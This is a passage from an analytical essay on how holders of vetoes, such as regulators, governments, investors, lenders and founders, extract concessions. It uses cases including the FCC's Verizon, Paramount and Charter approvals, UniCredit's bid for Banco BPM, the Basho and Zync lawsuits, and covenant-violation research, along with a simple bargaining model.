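A condition is probably a cure when the problem it addresses would disappear if the firm dropped the merger. If the problem would continue unchanged, the condition is a policy condition, and the official is using the merger to deal with something else.

An observer can also ask what the official could have done if the firm had never needed consent. A regulator that thinks a company's hiring practices are illegal can investigate, produce evidence and impose a penalty that the company can challenge. If the regulator has no power over those practices, or doesn't want to prove its case, it can instead demand changes to them as a condition of approving a pending merger.

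Unions, competitors and campaigners often ask regulators to attach conditions to mergers, and regulators often refuse because the complaints have nothing to do with the deal. An agency that refuses on these grounds but welcomes an equally unrelated promise from the merging firms is probably following its own preferences.

Personal favours are harder to detect because officials have strong reasons to keep them out of the written decision. Signs include a payment made outside the formal proceeding, a benefit that goes to a named politician, or a demand that would make no sense under a different officeholder. A politician who brings jobs home helps the workers and may also win votes, and it is hard to tell which motive mattered more. Courts apply their own tests of *nexus*, a real connection between a condition and the harm the veto exists to prevent, but an outsider can learn something by checking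 for these simpler signs.

### Verizon drops its diversity programmes

The FCC has a veto over many mergers because a buyer needs its approval to take over a company's licences. The agency must find that the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". If it cannot, it must send the application to a hearing, and the delay alone can end a deal. An earlier attempt to buy TEGNA collapsed in 2023, about three months after FCC staff ordered a hearing.

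In September 2024 Verizon agreed to buy Frontier, a fibre-optic internet provider, for about $20 billion including debt. In February 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, began investigating Verizon's diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Carr said the investigation could be a factor in the Frontier deal, according to Insurance Journal's *FCC Approves Verizon Deal to Acquire Frontier After DEI Changes* (2025). He had also said he was prepared to block mergers over "invidious" forms of DEI, as Fierce Network's *Verizon ditches DEI to get its Frontier deal quickly approved* reports.

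Verizon wrote to Carr on 15 May 2025 that it was closing its DEI team, reassigning the staff and removing references to DEI from its manuals, and that it would stop setting diversity goals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Verizon Wins FCC Nod for Frontier Deal After Ditching DEI*. FCC staff approved Verizon's merger with Frontier the next day.

In the approval order, *Frontier Communications Parent, Inc. and Verizon Communications, Inc. Application for Consent* (2025), FCC staff wrote that a merger benefit counts only if it is related to the transaction, can be verified and is likely to reach consumers. They listed Verizon's letter among the benefits. They wrote that the commitment would strengthen Verizon's investment and service quality, but did not explain how closing a DEI team would do that.

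The FCC staff were much stricter with everyone else. The Communications Workers of America, a union, wanted Verizon to hire more of its own staff and use fewer subcontractors. Smaller telecoms companies wanted Verizon to connect with their networks using newer technology. Intrado, an emergency-call company, wanted Verizon to check the effect on 911 services before shutting down old circuits. The staff refused all of these requests, mostly because the problems existed before the merger or affected the whole industry. Verizon's DEI programmes also existed before the merger, and Carr was targeting such programmes at other companies too.

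In the staff's defense, Verizon promised to apply its new policies to Frontier after the purchase, and that part does depend on the merger. The staff were also refusing to impose conditions against Verizon's will, whereas Verizon had volunteered the DEI changes. DEI was not the only unrelated promise that counted, since the staff accepted another late offer from Verizon about its dealings with the contractors who build cell towers. But calling the DEI changes voluntary is generous, because Verizon promised them to an official who had already announced what might make him block the deal.

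Verizon probably gave up little by dropping DEI programmes, relative to a $20 billion acquisition. It told the FCC that it had already been evaluating the programmes as regulation changed, so it might have dropped some of them anyway. Employees who valued the programmes may have lost more than the company did.

The promise complicated Verizon's dealings with another veto holder. California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, also had to approve the merger, and it has a policy of encouraging utilities to buy from a diverse range of suppliers. It added the FCC letter to the issues in its own review. Verizon argued in testimony that its promises were consistent with California law and that a regulated company sometimes has to satisfy different federal and state requirements. CPUC's *Proposed Decision Granting Transfer of Control Subject to Conditions* would have let the deal proceed on California's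 own conditions. When two veto holders want opposite things, a concession to one can lead the other to demand more, so the firm should count that increase as part of k.

The FCC accepted a similar promise from Charter, a cable company that was buying much of its rival Cox for $34.5 billion. Charter sent its letter on DEI on 27 February 2026, and FCC staff approved the deal the same day, again calling the commitment "firm and definite". Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves $34.5 Billion Charter-Cox Merger* reported that Carr had by then made clear that approval required such commitments. The timing of the letters was therefore probably not a coincidence.

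Charter also promised to move Cox's overseas customer-service jobs to the United States within 18 months. This promise is arguably more related to the merger, since Charter could not move Cox's jobs without owning Cox. But it is still a policy condition, because it does nothing about the loss of a competitor. The campaign group Public Knowledge had argued that the merger would weaken broadband competition, but the FCC rejected its claims, Fierce Network reports.

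### Skydance and the CBS newsroom

In 2024, the film company Skydance agreed to buy Paramount, the owner of the CBS television network, for $8 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began its review that September and took more than ten months. During the review, a conservative law group called the Center for American Rights asked the FCC to attach conditions to its approval about bias at CBS News and diversity in hiring.

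In January 2025 the companies objected that conditions about viewpoints would replace CBS's editorial judgement and amount to an attack on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. They also argued that the FCC itself had recognised that employment discrimination claims fell outside its remit. The Center replied with a list of suggestions, including an independent ombudsman to handle complaints about CBS.

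On 22 July Skydance sent Carr two letters. One promised to end Paramount's DEI programmes and start no new ones. The other promised news and entertainment with viewpoints from across the political spectrum and, for at least two years, an ombudsman who would review complaints of bias and report to the company's president. KION, a California television station, reports that Skydance also committed to a "comprehensive review" of CBS. Two days later Carr told reporters that the commitments would be part of "the mix" in judging the deal's benefits, according to Communications Daily's *Gomez* (2025). The FCC approved the deal the same day.

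The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025) shows that the agency treated unions' requests differently from Skydance's promises. Hollywood unions had asked the FCC to make Paramount keep minimum levels of station staff and of programming made by their members. The FCC answered that other agencies generally handle labour matters, and that the First Amendment and the Communications Act barred it from requiring such programming. In the same document, it welcomed Skydance's promises about hiring and the political balance of programming.

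The legal status of those promises is unclear. The FCC called its approval "not conditional" in a footnote, but it made its final findings "subject to the commitments" in the order. It might therefore struggle to enforce the promises. But it has other ways to encourage compliance. CBS will need the agency's approval for future licences and deals, and the FCC kept open a separate case about whether CBS distorted the news when it edited an interview with Kamala Harris in 2024.

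The concessions may also have included personal favours. President Trump had sued Paramount and CBS over that interview, and Paramount settled for $16 million in July 2025. *Letter from Ranking Member Blumenthal to FCC Chair Brendan Carr* (Blumenthal, 2025) cites the settlement and Trump's claim that CBS's new owner would give him $20 million of airtime. KION describes reports of a "side deal" for at least $15 million of public service announcements promoting Trump-aligned causes.

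The FCC described matters relating to the lawsuit as unrelated to its review. Its order does not show that it demanded the settlement, and companies settle weak claims for many reasons. But the company paid to settle the president's claim while an agency led by his chosen chairman was deciding whether to allow an $8 billion deal. If the settlement helped secure approval, it belongs with the personal favours. The evidence that it helped is circumstantial, and much weaker than the evidence that the FCC wanted the promises on DEI.

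### The public-interest defence and the dissent

In letters to members of Congress, Carr (2026) defends the DEI commitments as ordinary enforcement of anti-discrimination law. He points out that the opening section of the Communications Act refers to communications "without discrimination on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, or sex", and that the FCC has equal-employment rules. The agency has to weigh a merger's harms against its benefits, and the applicants have to show that the benefits are greater. On this view, a company that stops discriminating benefits the public, and the FCC may count that benefit in the merger's favor.

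The defence has some force, since Congress gave the FCC a much broader standard than it gave competition authorities. The passage quoted from the Act is weaker support than it looks, because it is about making communication services available to everyone. The employment rules are more relevant, but the FCC did not find that Verizon, Paramount or Charter had broken them. Carr's own letters describe another route, an FCC investigation into whether Disney discriminated in hiring, pay and promotion. He writes that the agency will follow the facts and the law and has made no final decision. Verizon changed its policies before the agency had proved any such discrimination.

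In a statement released by the FCC (2025), Carr justified Skydance's promises about CBS by saying that Americans no longer trusted the national media to report fairly, and that the promises could help win back that trust. Although many people would like fairer news, a government official would be deciding what counts as fair while holding a veto over the broadcaster's sale.

Gomez dissented from the Paramount decision, arguing that the FCC had pressured Paramount into a private settlement, intervened in employment matters that belonged to other agencies, and imposed "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions". Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, also complained that the agency had buried the outcome of "backroom negotiations" with Verizon and T-Mobile. FCC staff had approved the Verizon deal without a vote by the commissioners. A week after that approval,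 she called the FCC's pressure on companies to end DEI programmes "sinister", as Communications Daily's *Gomez Criticizes FCC Order Approving Verizon/Frontier* (2025) reports. In 2026 she called Charter's decision to eliminate DEI "shameful", according to Fierce Network.

Gomez overstated the novelty of the mechanism against editorial bias. The FCC had relied on a similar one when it approved Comcast's purchase of NBC in 2011, and it cited that case in the Paramount order. Her objection to the employment conditions, that other agencies handle such matters, is stronger because the FCC gave the same reason when it turned down the unions.

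All three sets of promises were also easy for the companies to fulfill. An ombudsman's salary is trivial next to an $8 billion acquisition, and a company can close a DEI team in weeks. These cases are therefore good evidence that an official can use a veto to obtain unrelated concessions, but they offer little evidence that such concessions destroy much of a merger's value for the firm. The more serious harm may fall on people outside the bargain, including journalists who become more cautious about a story.

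### UniCredit walks away

Italy's government asked for much more. In November 2024 UniCredit, one of the country's two largest banks, offered about €10 billion of its own shares for a smaller rival, Banco BPM. Both banks are Italian, but Italy's golden power also covers some domestic deals. In April 2025 the government allowed the purchase on several conditions. UniCredit challenged the conditions in the regional administrative court in Rome, which ruled in July.

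| Condition | Possible connection with the purchase | Court's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Russia within nine months | Banco BPM's savers would become customers of a bank with a Russian business | Upheld |
| Keep both banks' ratio of loans to deposits in Italy from falling for five years | The merged bank might lend less to Italian firms | Annulled in part, over the five-year term |
| Maintain the level of project finance in Italy | The merged bank might finance fewer Italian projects | Annulled |
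| Keep the share of Italian securities held by Anima, Banco BPM's fund manager, from falling for at least five years | A new owner might move Italian savings abroad | Upheld |

The lending conditions are the closest to cures, since a merger between two large lenders could well reduce credit to small businesses. The condition on Anima is more ambiguous. It might protect Italian companies that need investors, but Italy's heavily indebted government also benefits when a large fund manager keeps buying its bonds. The demand to leave Russia is a policy condition, because UniCredit owned its Russian bank before it bid for Banco BPM and would still own it if the bid failed. The government defended the demand as a matter of national security, and the court accepted that the government could make it.

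The European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, had already approved the deal in June on the condition that UniCredit sell 209 branches in areas where the two banks competed. That condition directly addressed the loss of competition from the merger. In July the Commission told Italy that, in its preliminary view, Italy's golden-power conditions might breach EU law. When the Commission reviews a merger, national governments may intervene only to protect certain legitimate interests, and the Commission doubted that Italy had justified its conditions. In November 2025 it opened formal proceedings over Italy's use of the golden power in banking.

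By then UniCredit had dropped its bid. It withdrew on 22 July 2025, the day before the offer was due to close, saying it had not been able to resolve the golden-power conditions. In terms of the model, the firm judged that k was larger than V. It had won part of its case in court and had the Commission's support, but it still faced the demand to leave Russia and the risk of penalties if it read an unclear condition differently from the government, both of which count toward k.

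V may have been small to begin with. Banco BPM's board opposed the bid, and the bank's share price had risen above the value of UniCredit's offer, so UniCredit would probably have had to pay more to win. Modest conditions could then have been enough to make it withdraw. Nobody outside UniCredit knows V or what the conditions would have cost, and the withdrawal shows only that UniCredit thought the cost was larger than V.

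The government may also have been content with the outcome. It had hoped for some time that Banco BPM would help form a third large banking group around Monte dei Paschi, a bank the state had rescued. The conditions alone don't show whether ministers wanted to stop UniCredit or sincerely wanted the concessions. Asking for more than the deal was worth allowed them to stop the bid without the embarrassment of an outright refusal. But if they wanted the concessions, they asked for too much, because UniCredit had no obligation to leave Russia or protect lending once it dropped the bid.

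Similar negotiations over foreign buyers may become more common. ECGI reports that in December 2025 EU institutions provisionally agreed to require every member state to screen foreign investment, but leave each decision to the national government.

### When trading across issues helps

Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett defended linkage in 1979, arguing that it can help countries reach agreements when each issue alone would mostly benefit one side and cash payments are difficult. For example, one country might give way on fishing and the other on trade, leaving both better off. James Sebenius showed a few years later that adding an issue to a negotiation can make an agreement possible, but can also prevent one.

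The same is true of a veto over a firm. Suppose a telecoms company is digging up roads anyway and can connect rural schools at a cost of 1, and the public values the connections at 5. If the merger is worth V = 10 to the firm and does c = 2 of harm to the public, then approving it in exchange for the connections leaves the firm with a gain of 9 and the public with a gain of 3. The joint gain is 12, compared with 8 from plain consent, because the connections are worth 4 more to the public than they cost the firm. Linkage can even make a merger worth approving when plain consent would do more harm than good. If V = 3 and c = 4, plain consent produces a joint loss of 1, but adding the schools produces a joint gain of 3.

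Even a wasteful concession can be better than a refusal. The joint gain was 2 with the factory, compared with 8 under plain consent and zero after a refusal. Whether a ban on linkage would help therefore depends on what the holder would do under the ban. In this example, the ban raises the expected joint gain if the chance of plain consent is above one in four, and lowers it if the chance is smaller.

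A private investor that loses 2 from a merger will refuse consent unless it gets something in return, so a ban could do real damage. A regulator that finds no harm does not need compensation to approve a merger. The FCC found no material harm in either the Verizon or the Skydance deal, and it credited both with ordinary benefits such as new investment. By its own findings, c was close to zero, and it had good grounds to approve both mergers without the letters on DEI. It is therefore fairer to compare the concessions with consent without them, and they count as an improvement only if they are worth more than they cost.

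For that comparison, b must measure the concession's value to the public, excluding any private benefit to an official, and k must include the losses of employees, viewers and anyone else who is not part of the negotiation. It also matters whether the government could get the same thing more cheaply. If connecting schools is worthwhile, a legislature can fund it openly and choose the cheapest builder, whereas a merger condition gives the job to whichever company happens to need approval that year.

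Officials who get used to tying approval to unrelated demands also have a reason to object to more deals. Firms adapt too. Charter already kept all its own sales and service jobs in the United States, according to the FCC (2026), so it may have planned to extend the policy to Cox anyway. A company that expects to trade such promises for approval has a reason to save them for its next merger.

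## How blocking a firm's financing pushes it towards the blocker's terms

A startup that is short of cash will take whichever deal an investor with a veto leaves open. If that investor has also made an offer, it can block the others and wait for the startup to accept its terms, so it does not need to sell its consent.

Suppose the startup has three months of cash left. An outside fund offers to invest on terms that would leave the founders and other shareholders with stakes worth $30 million. The investor with the veto offers terms that would leave them with $12 million. If the startup closes, they will get $2 million from the sale of its assets. The board would prefer the outside offer, but once the investor vetoes it, the board can only accept the investor's terms or close the startup, so it accepts the terms. The shareholders end up $18 million worse off than they would have been under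 the outside offer.

The result is close to the investor selling its consent for $18 million. The outside offer is worth $28 million more than closing (V in the bargaining formula), and the investor takes $18 million of that. But a startup that is short of cash cannot pay $18 million for permission, and a new fund will not want its money to go to an existing investor. The investor's own deal avoids this problem because the investor collects the $18 million in shares. Shares can also carry votes and board seats, so an investor that started with only a veto can gain the power to direct the firm.

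The investor can block an outside offer without openly refusing consent, by leaving the request unanswered until the company runs out of cash and the offer lapses. Other funds that expect a veto may not make an offer, since they would first have to spend weeks examining the company.

### How Basho ran out of other offers

Basho Technologies, an American database company, went through nearly all of this between 2012 and 2014. The most detailed account comes from the judge who tried the resulting lawsuit and could read the investor's internal emails (Laster, 2018, *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*).

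Georgetown, an investment firm run by the lawyer Chester Davenport, first invested in Basho in February 2011. A year later it offered another $10 million, but Basho's chief executive, Don Rippert, and others objected that the deal would give Georgetown majority control. In June 2012 Basho completed a different round, Series F, in which Georgetown invested $5 million and received an option to invest $5 million more. Basho had kept Georgetown below a majority of the votes, but it had also promised not to issue shares ranking equal to or ahead of the Series F shares unless the holders of most Series F shares agreed, and Georgetown held most of them.

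Davenport understood the value of this promise. He wrote that Georgetown was now "the sole life line of the Company for money" until 2013. He planned to demand full control in exchange for the second $5 million and then sell the company quickly.

In September 2012 Rippert obtained a signed term sheet from Updata, a venture-capital firm, to invest $10 million at a valuation of $71 million before the new money. The deal would have removed some of Georgetown's blocking rights. Georgetown refused its consent and offered a loan instead, and the board broke off talks with Updata. The loan eventually came to $7.5 million at 7.5 per cent interest, and Georgetown could convert it into shares. Georgetown also made Basho hire Cowen, an investment bank with which Georgetown had a long relationship. Tokyo Electron Devices, a customer, wanted to invest $3.75 million at a higher valuation of $81.5 million.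 Georgetown allowed this only after Basho had agreed to the loan, by which time Rippert had resigned.

The loan gave Georgetown a second way to control Basho's cash. Basho could ask for up to $1.5 million a month. Georgetown paid the first request on time in the spring of 2013, but took six to eight weeks to pay each of the next three in full. Davenport wrote that he wanted to force the managers to cooperate. Georgetown was breaking its contract here rather than using a veto.

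Basho had few offers partly for reasons unrelated to Georgetown. By August 2013 Cowen had approached 84 investors, and only one, Battery Ventures, had expressed interest. Battery dropped out because of Basho's competitors, stage of growth and unpredictable market. Georgetown did drive away another firm, NewSpring. It considered NewSpring's proposal for a joint investment "too attractive to the new investors and not sufficiently attractive to us".

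On 4 November 2013 Georgetown proposed its own round, Series G, and gave Basho 72 hours to answer. A committee of three directors rejected the terms. Davenport then threatened to stop paying out the loan, and the committee changed its mind. The new chief executive, Greg Collins, kept looking for alternatives and on 21 November received a better offer from Southeast, an investment group. Davenport told his colleagues to "play along with them until time runs out". For the next two months he alternated between supporting Southeast's deal and attacking it. In one email he proposed to hold back Georgetown's demands until it was too late for Basho to find anyone else.

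| Term | Southeast's offer, November 2013 | Georgetown's final terms, January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New money from the investor | $12.5 million, with up to $10 million later | $2.5 million |
| Yearly dividend, accumulating | 5 per cent | 8 per cent |
| Board seats the investor fills | 2 of 9 | 4 of 7 |
| Votes per share after conversion | 1 | 10 |
| Fee to the investor | $100,000 once | $200,000 a year |

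Southeast's funding was never certain, because it raised money from its backers separately for each deal and the most important backer, Tom Noonan, had not committed. In January 2014 Noonan and another backer asked the earlier investors to give up most or all of their liquidation preferences, which are rights to receive a fixed amount before other shareholders when a company is sold. Investors want a veto so that they can resist such requests, and Davenport's refusal would have been unremarkable if he had done nothing else.

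Noonan withdrew on 17 January. At 10.40 that night Georgetown sent its final proposal and demanded an answer by six the next evening. One director believed Basho could not make its next payroll, and the board accepted. Georgetown received a majority of the votes and of the board seats in exchange for $2.5 million of new money and the conversion of its loan.

Georgetown did not profit from the terms. It had expected other investors to supply the remaining $15 million of the round, but only $67,500 had come in by mid-March. According to Laster, investors saw the harsh terms as a warning about how Georgetown treated its partners. In March 2015 another fund proposed to lead a $45 million round at a valuation of $130 million, but Georgetown blocked that too because the new shares would have diluted its stake. Basho went into receivership in 2017 with its shares worthless.

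### When blocking becomes control

A shareholder may normally use its votes and contractual rights for its own benefit. It owes duties to the company and the other shareholders only if it controls the company. Georgetown did not have a majority of the votes before Series G, so the plaintiffs had to prove that it had actually controlled the decision to accept Series G.

Laster held that a shareholder can gain control over a decision partly by using contractual rights to cut off a company's other options. But he quoted an earlier ruling that "the potential ability to exercise control is not sufficient", and added that a blocking right alone is highly unlikely to amount to control. In a footnote meant to reassure venture investors, he wrote that he would not have found control if Georgetown had only refused consent. Georgetown had also withheld loan payments, misled directors and Southeast,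 threatened to sue executives personally, and given the company's bank instructions without the managers' knowledge.

Laster noted that a profitable firm, or one that can borrow, may have little to fear from an investor that can block new shares. Basho, however, was losing money and had few assets to offer a lender. In principle it could have sold shares ranking below Series F without Georgetown's consent, but few new investors want to rank below existing ones in a company that may fail.

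Once Laster had found that Georgetown exercised control, Georgetown had to prove that the deal was fair. It argued that nobody had made a better offer that Basho could accept. Laster rejected the argument because Georgetown had driven away the most interested investors. The lack of a better offer is good evidence of a fair price when a company has searched widely in a normal market, but a holder that has removed the firm's alternatives cannot use their absence to justify its terms.

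Laster calculated the damages from two valuations that Basho had commissioned for tax purposes, which put its ordinary shares at 43 cents in December 2012 and 13 cents when Series G closed in January 2014. At those prices, the plaintiffs' holdings had fallen from about $20.3 million to $2.8 million, so he awarded them the difference of about $17.5 million. He awarded the remaining $2.8 million for Georgetown's conduct after the deal, when the shares lost the rest of their value.

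The $17.5 million is what the plaintiffs lost, not the price of Georgetown's consent. Georgetown gained much less, if anything. The two valuations are also thirteen months apart, and Battery had turned Basho down for commercial reasons in that time. The figures don't show how much of the loss came from the veto and how much from the late loan payments and the deception.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2019, according to Troutman Pepper's *Controlling Stockholder or Member Status Under Delaware Law* (2021). The law firm reviewed dozens of Delaware rulings and found several in which plaintiffs had proved, or adequately alleged, that an investor had "weaponized" contractual rights to benefit itself at other investors' expense. The judge treated the investor as a controller in every one of these cases, including one in which the investor held only 28 per cent. This is unsurprising,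 since a judge who believes that an investor used its veto to force a deal on the company has nearly found control already. Delaware's 2025 statutory definition of a controlling stockholder may change the results of future cases.

### Zync and the investor that wanted no deal

Georgetown wanted Basho to take its money, but a veto holder with another business to protect may prefer that the firm get no money from anyone. Zync, a startup that made streaming entertainment for cars, accuses Porsche of using its veto this way. In May, Laster (2026) refused to dismiss the claims in *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.*

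The judge has not decided whether Zync's allegations are true. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the properly stated facts in the complaint and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, a standard closer to "possible" than to "probable". The account below is therefore Zync's version of events.

Porsche's investment arm agreed to put $2.9 million into Zync through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, and also received 5 per cent of the company. It appointed one of Zync's three directors, Christian Knörle, a Porsche employee. Without his approval, Zync could not merge, change its charter or issue most securities. The other two directors could outvote him on ordinary business but not on raising money.

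In December 2021 Porsche told Zync that it had chosen a different product for its own cars. That month a venture fund signed a term sheet for an investment round, which later grew to $10 million at a valuation of $40 million. Knörle said he could not approve the round without permission from his superior at Porsche. Four months later he announced that he would vote against it, and the deal fell through. By then BMW and Mercedes were both close to using Zync's technology.

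Porsche next discussed a short-term loan of $750,000, which it soon cut to $290,000. Knörle asked for Zync's confidential draft contract with Mercedes to help get the loan started, and Zync sent it. After Zync signed with Mercedes in June 2022, Porsche asked for a second board seat and a personal guarantee from the founder, Rana Sobhany, who refused. If this account is right, Porsche used Zync's need for cash to obtain a competitor's commercial terms, which its veto was never meant to provide.

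A private-equity fund then offered to invest $15 million if it also had a path to buying the whole company. Sobhany had suggested that $3.335 million of the fund's money go towards buying Porsche out, about 15 per cent more than the original $2.9 million note. Porsche postponed its answer and in October said that Knörle could approve the deal only if the fund agreed to cover any damages that he or Porsche might face. The fund refused. Knörle resigned at the end of the month, but Porsche kept its contractual rights. Partly for that reason, the fund still would not return, and Zync shut down.

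The complaint calls this a "catch and kill" strategy. Porsche allegedly makes a small investment in a promising startup, blocks its other funding, and then either uses the technology or keeps it from competitors. Porsche replied that it would have been irrational to destroy its own investment. The bargaining formula partly supports this reply, since a holder with a stake in the firm loses money by refusing. But Laster thought it reasonable to infer that Porsche could gain more by keeping a product from Mercedes and BMW than it would lose on a small investment. In the formula, c would then include the harm to Porsche's car business and might be larger than V, in which case no payment from Zync would be enough.

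Porsche's conduct could have more ordinary explanations. Large companies have slow committees, and an investment department that has lost interest in a startup may not answer its emails. A demand for protection against lawsuits could reflect caution. The complaint cites Sobhany's exchanges with other founders and executives as evidence of a deliberate strategy, and alleges that Knörle acknowledged the pattern. These claims have not yet gone to trial.

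Even on Zync's version of events, the ruling leaves a veto holder with a lot of freedom. Laster wrote that Porsche could have vetoed either investment if it thought the terms were too expensive, or harmful to Zync or to Porsche's own interests, but could not use the veto solely to harm the company. In a footnote, he quoted an earlier ruling that a party may not use a contractual right "like a mafia gangster", hurting the other side until it obeys.

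It will often be hard to tell whether an investor is using its veto to protect its own interests or to extort concessions. An investor that says "this deal dilutes me, and I will agree if you compensate me" is protecting its own interests. One that says "I will let you run out of money unless you give me a board seat" sounds more like an extortionist, but it can usually describe the board seat as compensation too. Keeping Zync's product from Mercedes would also serve Porsche's interests, though not any that it shared with Zync. Laster answered that the parties would never have agreed to such a use of the veto if someone had raised it when they signed the contract.

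Part of the case depends on the veto holder, Knörle, being a director, because he owed loyalty to Zync even when his employer wanted something else. A shareholder that uses its own contractual veto does not normally have that duty. In *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights*, Weinstein, Richter and colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank therefore advise investors to exercise vetoes as shareholders, avoid instructing their directors and keep a record of valid reasons for each refusal. An investor can follow all of this advice and still block the same deals. The lawyers also suggest that startups offer investors a right of first refusal instead of a veto, which would change more because an investor who dislikes an outside offer would have to match it.

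### What lenders obtain after a broken covenant

Basho and Zync reached court because the alleged conduct was extreme, so they are not evidence of how often investors use vetoes this way. Better statistics exist for lenders. A loan agreement often includes financial covenants, such as a promise to keep debt below a set multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand immediate repayment even if the borrower has not missed a payment, as Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* explains. Few borrowers have enough cash to repay at once, so most need the lender to waive the breach, and the lender can ask for something in return. This right is stronger than a veto over new financing because the lender can take back money the firm already has.

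In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the official filings of all American nonfinancial firms from 1996 to 2008 and found that between 10 and 20 per cent reported breaking a financial covenant in any given year. After a breach, these firms bought fewer companies, invested less, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. In a 2009 draft of the paper, they also found that these firms restructured and hired turnaround specialists more often.

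Lenders wrote some of these changes into the contract. Nini and colleagues found that the changes in investment and borrowing coincided with amended loan agreements that restricted the firm more tightly. But a loan agreement does not normally let a bank dismiss anyone, and they interpret the departures of chief executives as a sign of informal influence.

A firm that breaks a covenant is usually doing badly, and it might have cut its spending whatever the lender did. To address this problem, Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, used a regression discontinuity, which compares firms just on either side of a covenant threshold. If a covenant limits debt to four times earnings, a firm at 4.05 and a firm at 3.95 are in almost the same condition, but only the first has given its lender the right to demand repayment. Chava and Roberts found that investment dropped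 sharply after a violation. This is the best evidence that the lenders' new power caused the cuts, although the method is most informative about firms close to the threshold.

Lenders also seem to gain influence over boards, even when they have no right to appoint directors. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 per cent after a covenant violation, or roughly one more on a board that had five. Most of the new directors had links to creditors. Firms that appointed them were also more likely to issue new shares and to cut shareholder payouts, operating risk and the chief executive's cash pay.

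Nini and colleagues found that operating results and share prices improved after violations, and concluded that the lenders' actions raised the value of the average violating firm. According to slides accompanying a later study, *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*, share prices recovered by about half a percentage point a month. The study also used Census Bureau data on individual workplaces, and found that job losses, lower investment and closures were concentrated in side businesses and less productive sites. The changes were greatest where managers' interests differed most from shareholders', and where the main lenders had experience of the industry.

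This looks more like stopping waste than taking money from shareholders, but *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* acknowledges that early research found violations were costly to shareholders. Some firms would have recovered from a bad year without help, so the gain in value is harder to attribute to lenders than the fall in investment is. A higher share price also does not compensate the people who worked at the closed sites.

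Lenders probably behave better than Georgetown did partly because they rarely want to own the firm. A bank earns its interest and gets its loan back if the firm survives, so it has good reason to stop a wasteful acquisition but much less reason to block a sound investment from someone else. Georgetown had both a loan and a plan to take most of the proceeds from a sale, so it could gain from terms that left the other shareholders with less.

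### When founders and employees can block a sale

A party with little money at stake can also hold a veto. Suppose a startup is sold for $30 million, but its venture investors have liquidation preferences of $40 million. The founders and employees, who hold ordinary shares, would get nothing. If the sale needs their separate approval, they have no reason to vote for it unless the investors give them part of the proceeds.

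Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried (2010) collected data on sales of venture-backed firms in Silicon Valley and found that ordinary shareholders sometimes received money before the venture investors had collected their full preferences. These payments were more likely when the ordinary shareholders had more power to obstruct the sale, which depended partly on which state's corporate law governed the firm. The contracts alone would have given these shareholders nothing, so the payments are unusually direct support for the idea that people with a right to refuse can get money for not using it.

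The payments were usually small. In the example, if β = ½ and the cost of consent is zero, the ordinary shareholders would get half of whatever the investors gain from the sale, which could be many millions. But if founders hold out too long, the buyer may leave and the company may run out of cash, making their shares worthless as well. Many founders also need their investors' goodwill for their next job or startup. A study of completed sales also leaves out any sale that collapsed because the two sides could not agree, so it may understate the damage a blocking vote can do.

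### Why firms grant the veto anyway

Investors can reply, with good reason, that they might never have invested without a veto. Suppose an investor is considering paying $5 million for a minority stake in a startup that should be worth $6 million. Without a veto, there is a one-in-three chance that the majority will later issue senior shares to its friends and leave the stake worth $1.5 million. The stake is then worth only $4.5 million on average, so the investor doesn't buy it. With a veto over senior shares, the investor buys the stake and the startup gets the $5 million.

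The startup has to compare that benefit with the risk that the investor will misuse the veto. In the example at the start of this section, misuse cost the other shareholders $18 million. If the chance of misuse is 5 per cent, the veto costs them $0.9 million on average, which may be a reasonable price for a $5 million investment. At 30 per cent it costs them $5.4 million, and they would probably do better accepting a lower valuation from an investor who does not ask for a veto. Nobody has good figures for the chance of misuse, because investors who consent promptly do not appear in court reports.

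Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues (2018) write in *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* that consent rights like Georgetown's are commonplace in venture capital. This suggests that firms usually find them worth granting, although a founder with one offer and two months of cash may have little choice. Research on covenants also supports the investors' side. Chava and Roberts found the drop in investment mainly where conflicts of interest and gaps in information were relatively severe, and they argue that shifting control to lenders at such times can reduce bad investment decisions.

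An investor that misuses its veto can also suffer for it later. Georgetown could hardly find anyone to join its round, and it lost its investment and a lawsuit. But the risk of such losses restrains only investors who care about the firm's success or expect to need partners again. If Zync's account of Porsche is correct, Porsche wanted the startup to fail, and a carmaker does not depend on venture funds for its business.

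A veto's strength also depends on whose consent the firm needs. The NVCA template pools the investors' consent, but Basho gave the Series F investors a separate vote, and one of them, Georgetown, held most of the Series F shares. Georgetown might not have been able to block Updata if all the preferred shareholders had voted together.

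## How the threat of a veto changes decisions without a veto

Georgetown refused consent, and so did Porsche if Zync's account is right. Many veto holders never have to refuse, because a firm that expects a refusal changes its plan first. This depends on the firm believing that the holder would really refuse, which was an assumption in the bargaining formula.

### When a firm can call the bluff

In the merger example, V is 10, the holder's cost of consenting is 2, and equal bargaining weights put the price of consent at 6. Suppose the holder announces that it will refuse anything below 6, and the firm replies with a final offer of 3. The holder gains 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. A holder that cares only about this deal will accept, and a firm that knows this can ignore the announcement. But offering 1 would be a mistake, because the holder is better off refusing it.

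Sometimes a refusal would also hurt the veto holder. For example, a government might be able to veto a merger that would rescue a large employer. Blocking the merger would lead to job losses and lower tax revenue, so the government would approve it even without concessions. If the firm knows this, the government's threat to veto the merger isn't credible.

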